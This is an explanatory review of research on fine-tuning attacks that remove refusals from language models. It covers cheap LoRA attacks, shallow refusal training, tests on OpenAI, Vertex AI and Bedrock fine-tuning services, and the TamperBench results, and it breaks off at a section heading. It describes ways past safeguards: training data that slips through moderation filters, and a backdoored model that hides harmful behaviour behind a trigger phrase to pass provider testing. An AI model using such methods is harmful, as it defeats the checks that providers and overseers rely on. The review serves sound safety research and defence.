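# Can fine-tuning attacks on AI models be prevented? The evidence for open-weight and API-hosted models, and what it means for providers

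## What fine-tuning does to a model's refusals, and what is claimed about it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes those probabilities using numbers called weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in a set of examples.

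Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens of mostly unsorted text. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it only continues the text it is given, including harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to turn a base model into one that answers questions, and part of that work is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes the simplest version, which trains the model on harmful questions paired with refusals. Other versions compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the better one.

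Anyone with access to the training process can train a model further, which is called fine-tuning. For example, a firm can fine-tune a model to write database queries in the firm's own format, and fine-tuning providers sell this as a service. The procedure works just as well with examples that reward compliance. A fine-tuning attack uses it to make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers also use the broader term "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards.

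### Why it costs so little

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Training changes each matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W₀. Training this way takes a great deal of memory, and every customised version is as large as the original model.

Adapter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. The most relevant one here is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. They write the change to a weight matrix W₀ as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, d can be 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin ones together hold about 98,000 when r = 4. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs only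 a simple, low-rank change, and on the tasks they tried, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000, the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

Refusals are a simple change of this sort, whether a developer is adding them or an attacker is removing them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-weight chat model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor, and the model kept its scores on two tests of general ability. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost of removing refusals from a newer model of the same size at under $2.50. It also reported that the processor time needed had fallen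 from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Cheap training explains why many people can afford an attack. It doesn't explain why so little training is enough.

Part of the answer is what refusal training leaves alone. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to take out afterwards. Refusal training mostly doesn't try. A model that declines to explain how to break into a house still has whatever it learned about locks. (Some defences go after the knowledge itself, for instance by keeping it out of the pretraining data.)

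Refusal training mainly changes the start of a model's reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model with refusal training. It opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its reply begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Any model trained on enough text can continue a refusal, so a developer can get most of the visible safety of a chat model by changing only the first few tokens of its replies. Qi and colleagues also compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer, and found that they differed widely over the first few tokens and much less after that.

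A line of probability shows the weakness. Write x for the request, h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first few tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest given those tokens. Refusal training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. The second may stay near 1, in which case anything that restores the first makes the whole answer likely again. Qi and colleagues tracked a fine-tuning attack step by step and found that harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates, and that the model's predictions shifted most at the first few tokens.

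Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a theorem to explain why safety training may change little beyond the first tokens of a refusal. Training moves the weights less for a token that the model already predicts with confidence. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the rest of it, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Formally, if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then the sensitivity of its predictions there to any change in the weights is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. As ε shrinks, so does the training signal. The bound applies at the start of training, and its premise is an idealisation. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next refusal token climbed steeply after the opening and then levelled off well below 1, which supports the direction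 of the effect more than its size.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, focus instead on quantities of data. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training text and derive that training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the older dataset's size. Because there is orders of magnitude more pretraining data than refusal data, the model loses its refusals first and drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches much further than the stiffer one. The derivation needs strong simplifications, such as a vocabulary of only two tokens, but in their experiments performance did fall quickly at first and then much more slowly as the model neared its pretrained state.

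Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals less shallow by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The training cut harmful replies from 57.0% to 4.5% when an attack forced the model to begin with forty tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model, though in several cases less completely, so shallowness is not the whole problem.

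Newer work hasn't settled how deeply refusal training changes a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained refusals into three base models by three methods and traced which parts of each network produced them. Training on written-out reasoning about why a request is harmful produced a visibly different kind of refusal, which in two of the models was spread more evenly through the layers. But no method managed to avoid dependence on a few fragile parts, preserve general ability and allow small corrections all at once. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still took it as known that refusal training acts almost exclusively on the first few tokens. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more carefully concludes that the evidence fits selected models and settings but doesn't establish that this later training affects only style. That caution seems right, because most of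 the detailed measurements come from small open models and none of them rules out a training method that goes deeper.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody is attacking. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same fine-tuning left Google's Gemma almost unchanged, at 2.0%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates this kind of damage in the pathway between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

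### Open weights and hosted models

What an attacker and a defender can do depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. An API-hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers can use it, and sometimes fine-tune it, only through an online interface. Casper and colleagues set out most of the differences below. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add in *TamperBench* that defences that act during or after fine-tuning need someone in control of the fine-tuning.

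| | Open-weight model | API-hosted model with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker controls | The weights, the training method and all software around the model | The training examples, plus whatever settings the provider offers |
| Who can see the attack | Only the attacker | The provider, which runs the training and holds the result |
| Filters on requests and replies | The attacker can switch them off | The provider keeps them running |
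| When the defender can act | Before release only | Before, during and after fine-tuning |
| Rules of use | No central enforcement | The provider can check identities, watch usage and close accounts |
| After a mistake | Existing copies stay in use | The provider can patch or withdraw the model |

The difference in timing shown in the table matters a lot in practice. Qi and colleagues also tested a form of fine-tuning that keeps the first five tokens of a reply close to the original model's predictions. After an attack with harmful examples, 4.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well. A provider could impose this method on every customer, but someone with the weights on their own machine would use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

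Hosting a model offers little protection if the provider doesn't use the control that hosting gives it. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes experiments in which fine-tuning an OpenAI model on ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, overrode many of its safeguards. It argues that offering a fine-tuning interface brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open model.

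Some providers offer fine-tuning of other developers' open-weight models. They can screen their customers and inspect what those customers train, but a customer they turn away can download the same weights and fine-tune them elsewhere. Their checks therefore control little beyond what happens on their own machines.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

An attacker wants a model that answers, and also one whose answers are any good. Many early studies checked only for the absence of a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round refusals) with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found the replies generally vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, uses 313 harmful requests and a second model as grader. The grader records whether the reply is a refusal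 (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT scores a reply that complies by averaging its ratings for specificity and convincingness, so ratings of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that complies but is nonsense. Compared with human ratings of the same replies, StrongREJECT's scores were too high by 0.012 on average, while those from a simple search for refusal phrases were too high by 0.484. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders and found that StrongREJECT still performs consistently well, though the newer JADES agrees more closely with people.

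*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. A lower score after an attack suggests that the attack damaged the model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues chose the attack on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, purely for the highest StrongREJECT score, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Blind guessing would get roughly 10%. Their main results therefore count only attacks that reduce a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value, which for Qwen3-8B means staying above about 53%.

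An attack that removes a model's refusals but also most of its ability is weak, because the attacker gets bad help with anything difficult. The model can still earn a high StrongREJECT score, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high StrongREJECT score with an intact MMLU-Pro score shows that the refusals are gone and the general ability remains, but neither test measures whether the model can help with something dangerous that a search engine can't.

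### Four readings of "cannot be prevented"

The claim that fine-tuning attacks cannot be prevented has at least four readings:

1. Testers have been able to alter every model they have tried so far.
2. Every published defence fails against a determined attacker.
3. No defence of a given kind can succeed.
4. Nobody can stop serious harm from following.

Reading 1 requires the least evidence. For each model, one attack has to raise harmful compliance and leave general ability mostly intact, and the sample should cover different developers and sizes. *TamperBench* provides this kind of evidence for 21 open-weight models. A single model that resisted competent attackers would refute the claim, and successful attacks on any number of models can't prove that the next one is vulnerable.

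For reading 2, it matters who tests the defence. Casper and colleagues observe that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred training steps. The evidence therefore has to come from outside testers who vary their attacks and adapt them to the defence. Their reports must also define "determined" in terms of money or computing time. A defence can also fail without any attack if it damages the model's ordinary abilities. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) requires a defended model to keep those abilities and to resist training on harmful examples that the defence's designers never saw. It treats a third property, that the model can still learn harmless tasks, as desirable but optional.

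Experiments cannot establish reading 3, because they only test defences that someone has built. Establishing it requires a proof that specifies the class of defences and the attacker, and whose assumptions real models meet at least roughly. The same 2024 paper distinguishes strong resistance, which holds however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, which only makes the attack require more training than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which rules out strong resistance. For open weights this is almost trivially true, since an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could train a harmful model from scratch. The dispute is about weak resistance, and a proof relevant to it must address how much data and computing power an attack needs.

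Reading 4 is about the world outside the model, so defending it requires showing that altered models give people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, and that the remaining obstacles (materials, practical skill, police work, a provider's monitoring) don't stop them. Casper and colleagues regard even a narrower technical question as open, namely whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse, given that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Reading 4 could be false even if readings 1 and 2 are both true, because the altered models might contain no dangerous knowledge. It could also remain true after someone invents a defence that works, because an attacker can choose a model that doesn't have it.

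## Tests on commercial fine-tuning services, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Soon afterwards Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a customer could use the service to remove most of the model's refusals. (Xiangyu Qi went on to lead the 2024 study of shallow refusals.)

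The researchers used OpenAI's service as any paying customer could, and ran the same attacks on the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. The training examples did not overlap with the 330 instructions, so a high rate means the model had learned to comply in general, not just memorised a few answers.

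| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Llama-2-7B-Chat: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The attack with ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another ninety examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses by only three percentage points. With ten examples, the hosted model also had a higher rate than the open one, which suggests that keeping the weights private gave OpenAI no protection against this attack in 2023.

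OpenAI was already screening customers' training data when Qi and colleagues ran their attacks, but as far as they knew, none of the attacks triggered the screening. When they ran their hundred harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. They also had GPT-4 judge the same examples against OpenAI's usage policies, and it gave all hundred the worst grade. Much of the failure therefore came from a weak filter, which a provider could replace. But the researchers also wrote ten other examples that neither the moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged, and training on those raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3%.

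A provider can also test the finished model before letting the customer use it. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that would probably have passed such a test. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the 330 instructions as written, and 63.3% when they included a trigger phrase known only to the attacker.

Adding refusals to the customer's training data worked better, and a provider could do this for every job. Mixing a hundred refusals with the hundred harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. This large improvement took very little effort, but the model was still far more willing to help with harmful requests than the one OpenAI had released.

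### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues simulated a customer who means no harm by training models for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies with the highest harmfulness rating to almost a third of the test instructions. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to discuss images raised its rate of such replies from 0% to 18.8%. The 2024 study later measured a similar rise when the same model was trained to summarise conversations. The starting rates differ from row to row because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training.

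These effects are much smaller than those of harmful data, but they affect customers who have no reason to look for them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students, whose developers trust the original model's refusals. Screening the training data can't help them, because it contains nothing harmful. Testing the fine-tuned model would show the damage, and should be more reliable here than against an attacker, because an ordinary customer has no reason to build a model that hides anything.

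The test would need to be broad, because a provider that checked only for topics such as bomb-making could miss most of the increase in compliance. After fine-tuning on every harmless dataset, both models became more compliant with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with requests about other prohibited uses. The researchers suspected that the original refusal training had covered those four areas less well, but said the pretraining text could also be the cause.

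Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The model may forget some of its refusal training, which fits the later finding that further training changes refusals more easily than it changes what the model learned in pretraining. Or training a model to be as helpful as possible may conflict directly with training it to refuse. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

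### Nine hosted models in 2025

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and over the next two years providers tightened their screening. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks published in 2023 no longer worked. The team, mostly from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, wanted to know whether new attacks would work.

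They tested nine hosted models from three developers:

- **OpenAI**, through its own service: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.
- **Google**, through its Vertex AI service: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- **Anthropic**, through Amazon's Bedrock service: Claude 3 Haiku.

OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data for harmful content, but Vertex AI did not. The team could afford only a few attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the full comparison covers the other seven models.

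Murphy and colleagues used fine-tuning to make models unusually susceptible to a jailbreak. They compared ten combinations of fine-tuning and prompting, including jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning and fine-tuning without a jailbreak. They gave each resulting model sixty harmful requests in six categories and used GPT-4o mini to calculate StrongREJECT scores.

Before fine-tuning, the models resisted jailbreak prompts moderately well. Several strong prompts from other researchers scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The most effective kind of fine-tuning consistently raised scores to 0.8 or more across the models, close to the maximum. The partial tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same pattern.

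The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples gave GPT-4o a score of only about 0.35, while one variation raised it to 0.7 or more. Anyone who had tested only the ordinary attack would have concluded that GPT-4o's safeguards mostly survived. A low score may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a resistant model, and the same caution applies to a provider's tests of its own service. Murphy and colleagues don't know why their variations work so much better. They found that the jailbreak prompts that work best on an unaltered model also tend to make the strongest fine-tuning attacks, so a provider might save effort by looking for weaknesses with prompts first. However, they had few data points for this, and few of the prompts had much effect without fine-tuning.

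A fine-tuning job on the hosted models cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Making the version of GPT-4.1 without refusals took under an hour, including ten minutes of engineering. A cost of $50 would deter almost nobody. It is 250 times what Qi and colleagues paid, but the jobs and the models were too different for the increase to measure what screening achieved.

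There is better evidence that screening had some effect. Vertex AI did no screening, so Murphy and colleagues could compare the kind of training set they used on the screened services with one not designed to get past a filter. The second set produced a more harmful model, by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already close to the top of the scale. Bedrock's screening also blocked some of the attacks on Claude 3 Haiku outright. The filters of 2025 therefore restricted attackers, but they did not stop the best attack on any of the models.

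A stricter filter might stop the attack. Murphy and colleagues say that their strongest attacks were less covert than those in some earlier papers because they needed very little concealment to pass the screening. Against GPT-4, their approach produced a significantly more harmful model than a stealthier attack that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. If hiding an attack better generally makes it weaker, then each improvement in screening reduces the harm that gets through. Some harm will probably still get through. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, showed that checks which judge each example on its own cannot catch every attack, though this does not rule out checks that look beyond single examples.

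For comparison, Murphy and colleagues also attacked two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each fine-tuning job took about fifteen minutes on average, and ten harmful examples were again enough to remove almost all refusals. Harmless data alone did only limited damage to either model, whatever the training settings. Qi and colleagues found greater damage in 2023, but the two studies used different datasets and measures of harm, so it isn't safe to conclude that newer models no longer have this problem.

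### Does a fine-tunable model have an "evil twin"?

Murphy and colleagues conclude that, until someone finds safeguards that survive tampering, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the simultaneous release of its "evil twin". They describe this twin as "equally capable as the original model" and usable for any malicious purpose within its abilities.

The study gives good support to the claim that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The researchers picked the most powerful models that each developer then allowed customers to fine-tune, and they succeeded with all of them, on services with and without screening. For hosted models in 2025, this establishes "cannot be prevented" in its weakest sense, that testers could alter every model they tried. It is also evidence against two defences in use, the filters at OpenAI and Bedrock, as they stood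 in 2025. It can't show that every future filter will fail, and the word "any" in the conclusion is broader than a test of nine models can support.

The evidence for "equally capable" is weaker. Murphy and colleagues measured general ability with 570 questions from MMLU, the older and easier test on which MMLU-Pro builds. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. With 570 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss in the other three models. The published comparison covers only these four OpenAI models, so it doesn't directly support the claim for Gemini or Claude. Still, jailbreak-tuning preserved ability much better than many jailbreak prompts, which often make a model's answers noticeably worse.

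Another limitation of MMLU is that it tests harmless knowledge, while a criminal cares about harmful tasks. StrongREJECT uses harmful requests, but, as Murphy and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't show that an answer is correct or complete. The grader, GPT-4o mini, might well miss a wrong step in a chemical procedure. And since an internet search can answer the requests, even a score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the model gives a would-be criminal a great deal of extra help or none.

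Murphy and colleagues write in their abstract that the altered models will "fully comply" with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether a model that complies has enough knowledge to help with such weapons is a separate question, which they call critical and still unsolved in the field. They couldn't test harmful help in the real world, and a detailed public test could itself serve as a guide for criminals. They also tested only questions and answers. A model that writes code and runs it over many steps might be more useful to a criminal than any set of answers, but the study has no data on that.

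A hosted model stays under the provider's control after a customer alters it. The threat model in *Jailbreak-Tuning* includes screening of training data and limits on how much a customer can upload, but not account bans or live monitoring of the altered model. The paper shows that a customer could make such a model and get answers to a set of test questions, without testing how long a criminal could go on using it.

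How much this matters depends on what the criminal wants. Someone who wants a single set of instructions may get them before anyone at the provider looks. Someone who loses an account can open another and repeat the job for about $50, unless the provider checks who its customers are. But a group that wants to run a fraud for months would depend on a model it could lose at any time, and the provider would have a record of everything it asked. Such a group has good reason to prefer an open-weight model, even a somewhat weaker one. No provider can intervene there, so it is fair to say that the developer of an open-weight model also releases its "evil twin", as long as the altered model keeps its abilities.

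Because the models are old, the study provides only limited evidence about harm today. A twin can do only what the original could, and some of the originals had modest capabilities even at the time. AWS's announcement, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), described Claude 3 Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model and Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning any Claude model. Customers could not fine-tune anything larger, so the attack on Anthropic targeted its smallest model.

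The finding about refusals is less likely to be out of date. Murphy and colleagues report that newer models were in several cases easier to alter than older ones, with Gemini 2.0 Flash much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are too few models to establish a trend, but there is no sign in their data that refusals were becoming harder to remove as models improved. If that continued, the danger from fine-tuning would grow as providers opened more capable models to it.

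The paper's practical advice is therefore more convincing than its slogan. It recommends that companies test what a fine-tunable model can do before releasing it, and make a formal case that the model couldn't be used to cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. A provider can accept this advice without believing that the fine-tuned twin is exactly as capable as the original, or that monitoring is worthless. The provider only has to accept that refusals may not survive a customer's training, which the tests of 2023 and 2025 both support.

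### What customers can still fine-tune in December 2026

Most of the models in these tests are no longer open to fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, including customers' fine-tuned versions. Google Cloud scheduled the Gemini 1.5 models for retirement during 2025 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 1 June 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku became a "legacy" model in Bedrock's main regions on 10 March 2026, which ended new fine-tuning there, and AWS removed the model from the last listed regions in November.

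Four OpenAI models can still be fine-tuned, but only by existing customers. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service but will accept new jobs from active customers until 6 January 2027, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are not on its shutdown lists. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. In a February 2026 blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft said that from April it would be the only company to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its later schedule keeps training of all four models open to existing customers until at least April 2027. Training ended for everyone else when the base models were retired in October 2026.

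| Model | Where the researchers fine-tuned it | Did the service screen training data? | New fine-tuning in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | Yes, but weakly (2023) | No |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Yes | Existing customers of Microsoft |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Yes | Existing customers of OpenAI and Microsoft |
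| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | Google Vertex AI | No | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | Yes | No |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | The researchers' own training runs | No provider involved | Anyone with a copy of the weights |

Murphy and colleagues tested the GPT models on OpenAI's service, not Microsoft's, where most of the surviving models now are, so their results may not carry over. They warn of a similar difference at Google, where the same Gemini models behave quite differently on safety through Vertex AI than through the separate Gemini API. As of June 2026, the fine-tuned models on Microsoft's schedule were all versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, with none from the GPT-5 family.

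## TamperBench: 21 open-weight models tested in the same way

Developers have to build resistance to fine-tuning into an open-weight model before they release it, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. It was hard to say which of them worked, because teams tested their own methods differently. Hossain and colleagues, a group led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, built TamperBench, a free toolkit that runs the same attacks and measurements on any open-weight model. They presented it at the KDD conference in 2026, with results for 21 models.

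### Why earlier results were not comparable

Teams testing defences chose very different attacks, measures of harm and measures of the model's remaining ability. The defence TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested it on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 24 to 26 simulated attackers in each field and 500 training steps by default. T-Vaccine disturbs a model's internal activity during refusal training. Its designers tested it by making a tenth of the attacker's training data harmful and counting the model's harmful replies. These two sets of results don't show which defence was stronger.

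The choice of test can also determine whether a defence seems to work. The T-Vaccine paper reported harmful replies to 15% of requests on Llama-2-7B, and Hossain and colleagues got 7% when they repeated that test. When they then applied T-Vaccine to two newer Llama models and attacked those with harmful data alone, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.70. The second attack was much stronger, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer who knew only the first result would have expected far more protection. Casper and colleagues list tampering tests among the open technical problems of open-weight models.

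### How the test works

Sixteen of the 21 models are unmodified releases from three developers: Meta (Llama 3), Alibaba (Qwen3) and Mistral (Mistral 7B). They have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Eight are base models, and the other eight are the same models after post-training, which covers everything a developer does after pretraining, including refusal training. The remaining five models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which researchers added a defence before publishing the weights.

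Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways:

- Three attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples: one updates every weight, one uses LoRA, and one uses examples in another language.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, the method that Murphy and colleagues used against hosted models.
- Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, with and without LoRA, to imitate a user who means no harm.
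- One leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

The success of a fine-tuning attack depends on its settings, and a real attacker can try again after a failure. TamperBench therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with one of the eight kinds of fine-tuning, or 6,720 training runs in total. A search program used earlier results to pick the settings for each new trial. The ninth attack took seven to eight times as much compute per run, so TamperBench used fixed settings for it.

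Each trial ends with a StrongREJECT score and a score on 140 questions from MMLU-Pro. TamperBench discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

Under this limit, for example, LoRA training on harmful examples gave Qwen3-8B a StrongREJECT score of 0.81, and the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning gave 0.89. Without the limit, the search over full fine-tuning selects the model described earlier because it has the highest StrongREJECT score, even though its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A real attacker would prefer a trial that scored a little lower and left the model's ability intact.

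The limit is rough, though, because with 140 questions the margin of error on a score of 59% is about eight points either way, while the limit allows a fall of only six. Some of the models that passed may therefore have lost more than a tenth of their ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fell too, but there was no such link with scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An intact MMLU-Pro score is therefore good evidence that an altered model is still a competent general assistant, but much weaker evidence about whether it could help in a laboratory.

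### Results for the 21 models

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping the model's loss of ability within the limit. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the models, and its score averaged 0.84 across all 21. But it was only slightly more damaging than plain fine-tuning on harmful examples, which averaged 0.82 when it updated every weight and 0.81 with LoRA. For the hosted GPT-4o, by contrast, the choice of attack made a large difference. Someone who has the weights faces none of a provider's restrictions, so they have less need for a clever attack. Altering the internal activity of the 7- and 8-billion-weight models had comparatively mild effects.

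The exact scores depend on the grader. The figures above come from GPT-4o mini applying the StrongREJECT rubric. A smaller model trained to imitate such grades was stricter, giving the attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.76, compared with 0.85 from GPT-4o mini. The two graders largely agreed on which models did worse, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than a threshold like 0.74.

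The team also tried two larger models, with 30 trials per attack:

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA on harmful examples | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| Strongest jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |

There is no sign here that size protects a model, though two models and two attacks are a small sample.

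Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 afterwards. This shows that newer models can still lose refusals through harmless training, which the tests of hosted models had left open. But the figure probably overstates the usual damage, because the team also searched for the most harmful outcome here, and an ordinary user doesn't train a model forty times and keep the worst version.

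#### Opposite effects of post-training

In the Qwen3 family, models with refusal training were less harmful after the attacks than their base versions. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other sizes followed the same pattern. In the Llama family, the post-trained models generally ended up more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

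The parts of the StrongREJECT score suggest why. After an attack, Llama's base and post-trained versions refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. Post-training had made them good at answering questions, and they kept that skill when the refusals were gone. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions after the same attacks and gave worse harmful answers. But this was little protection for Qwen3-4B, where the best attack still reached 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the base version.

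#### How varied the sample is

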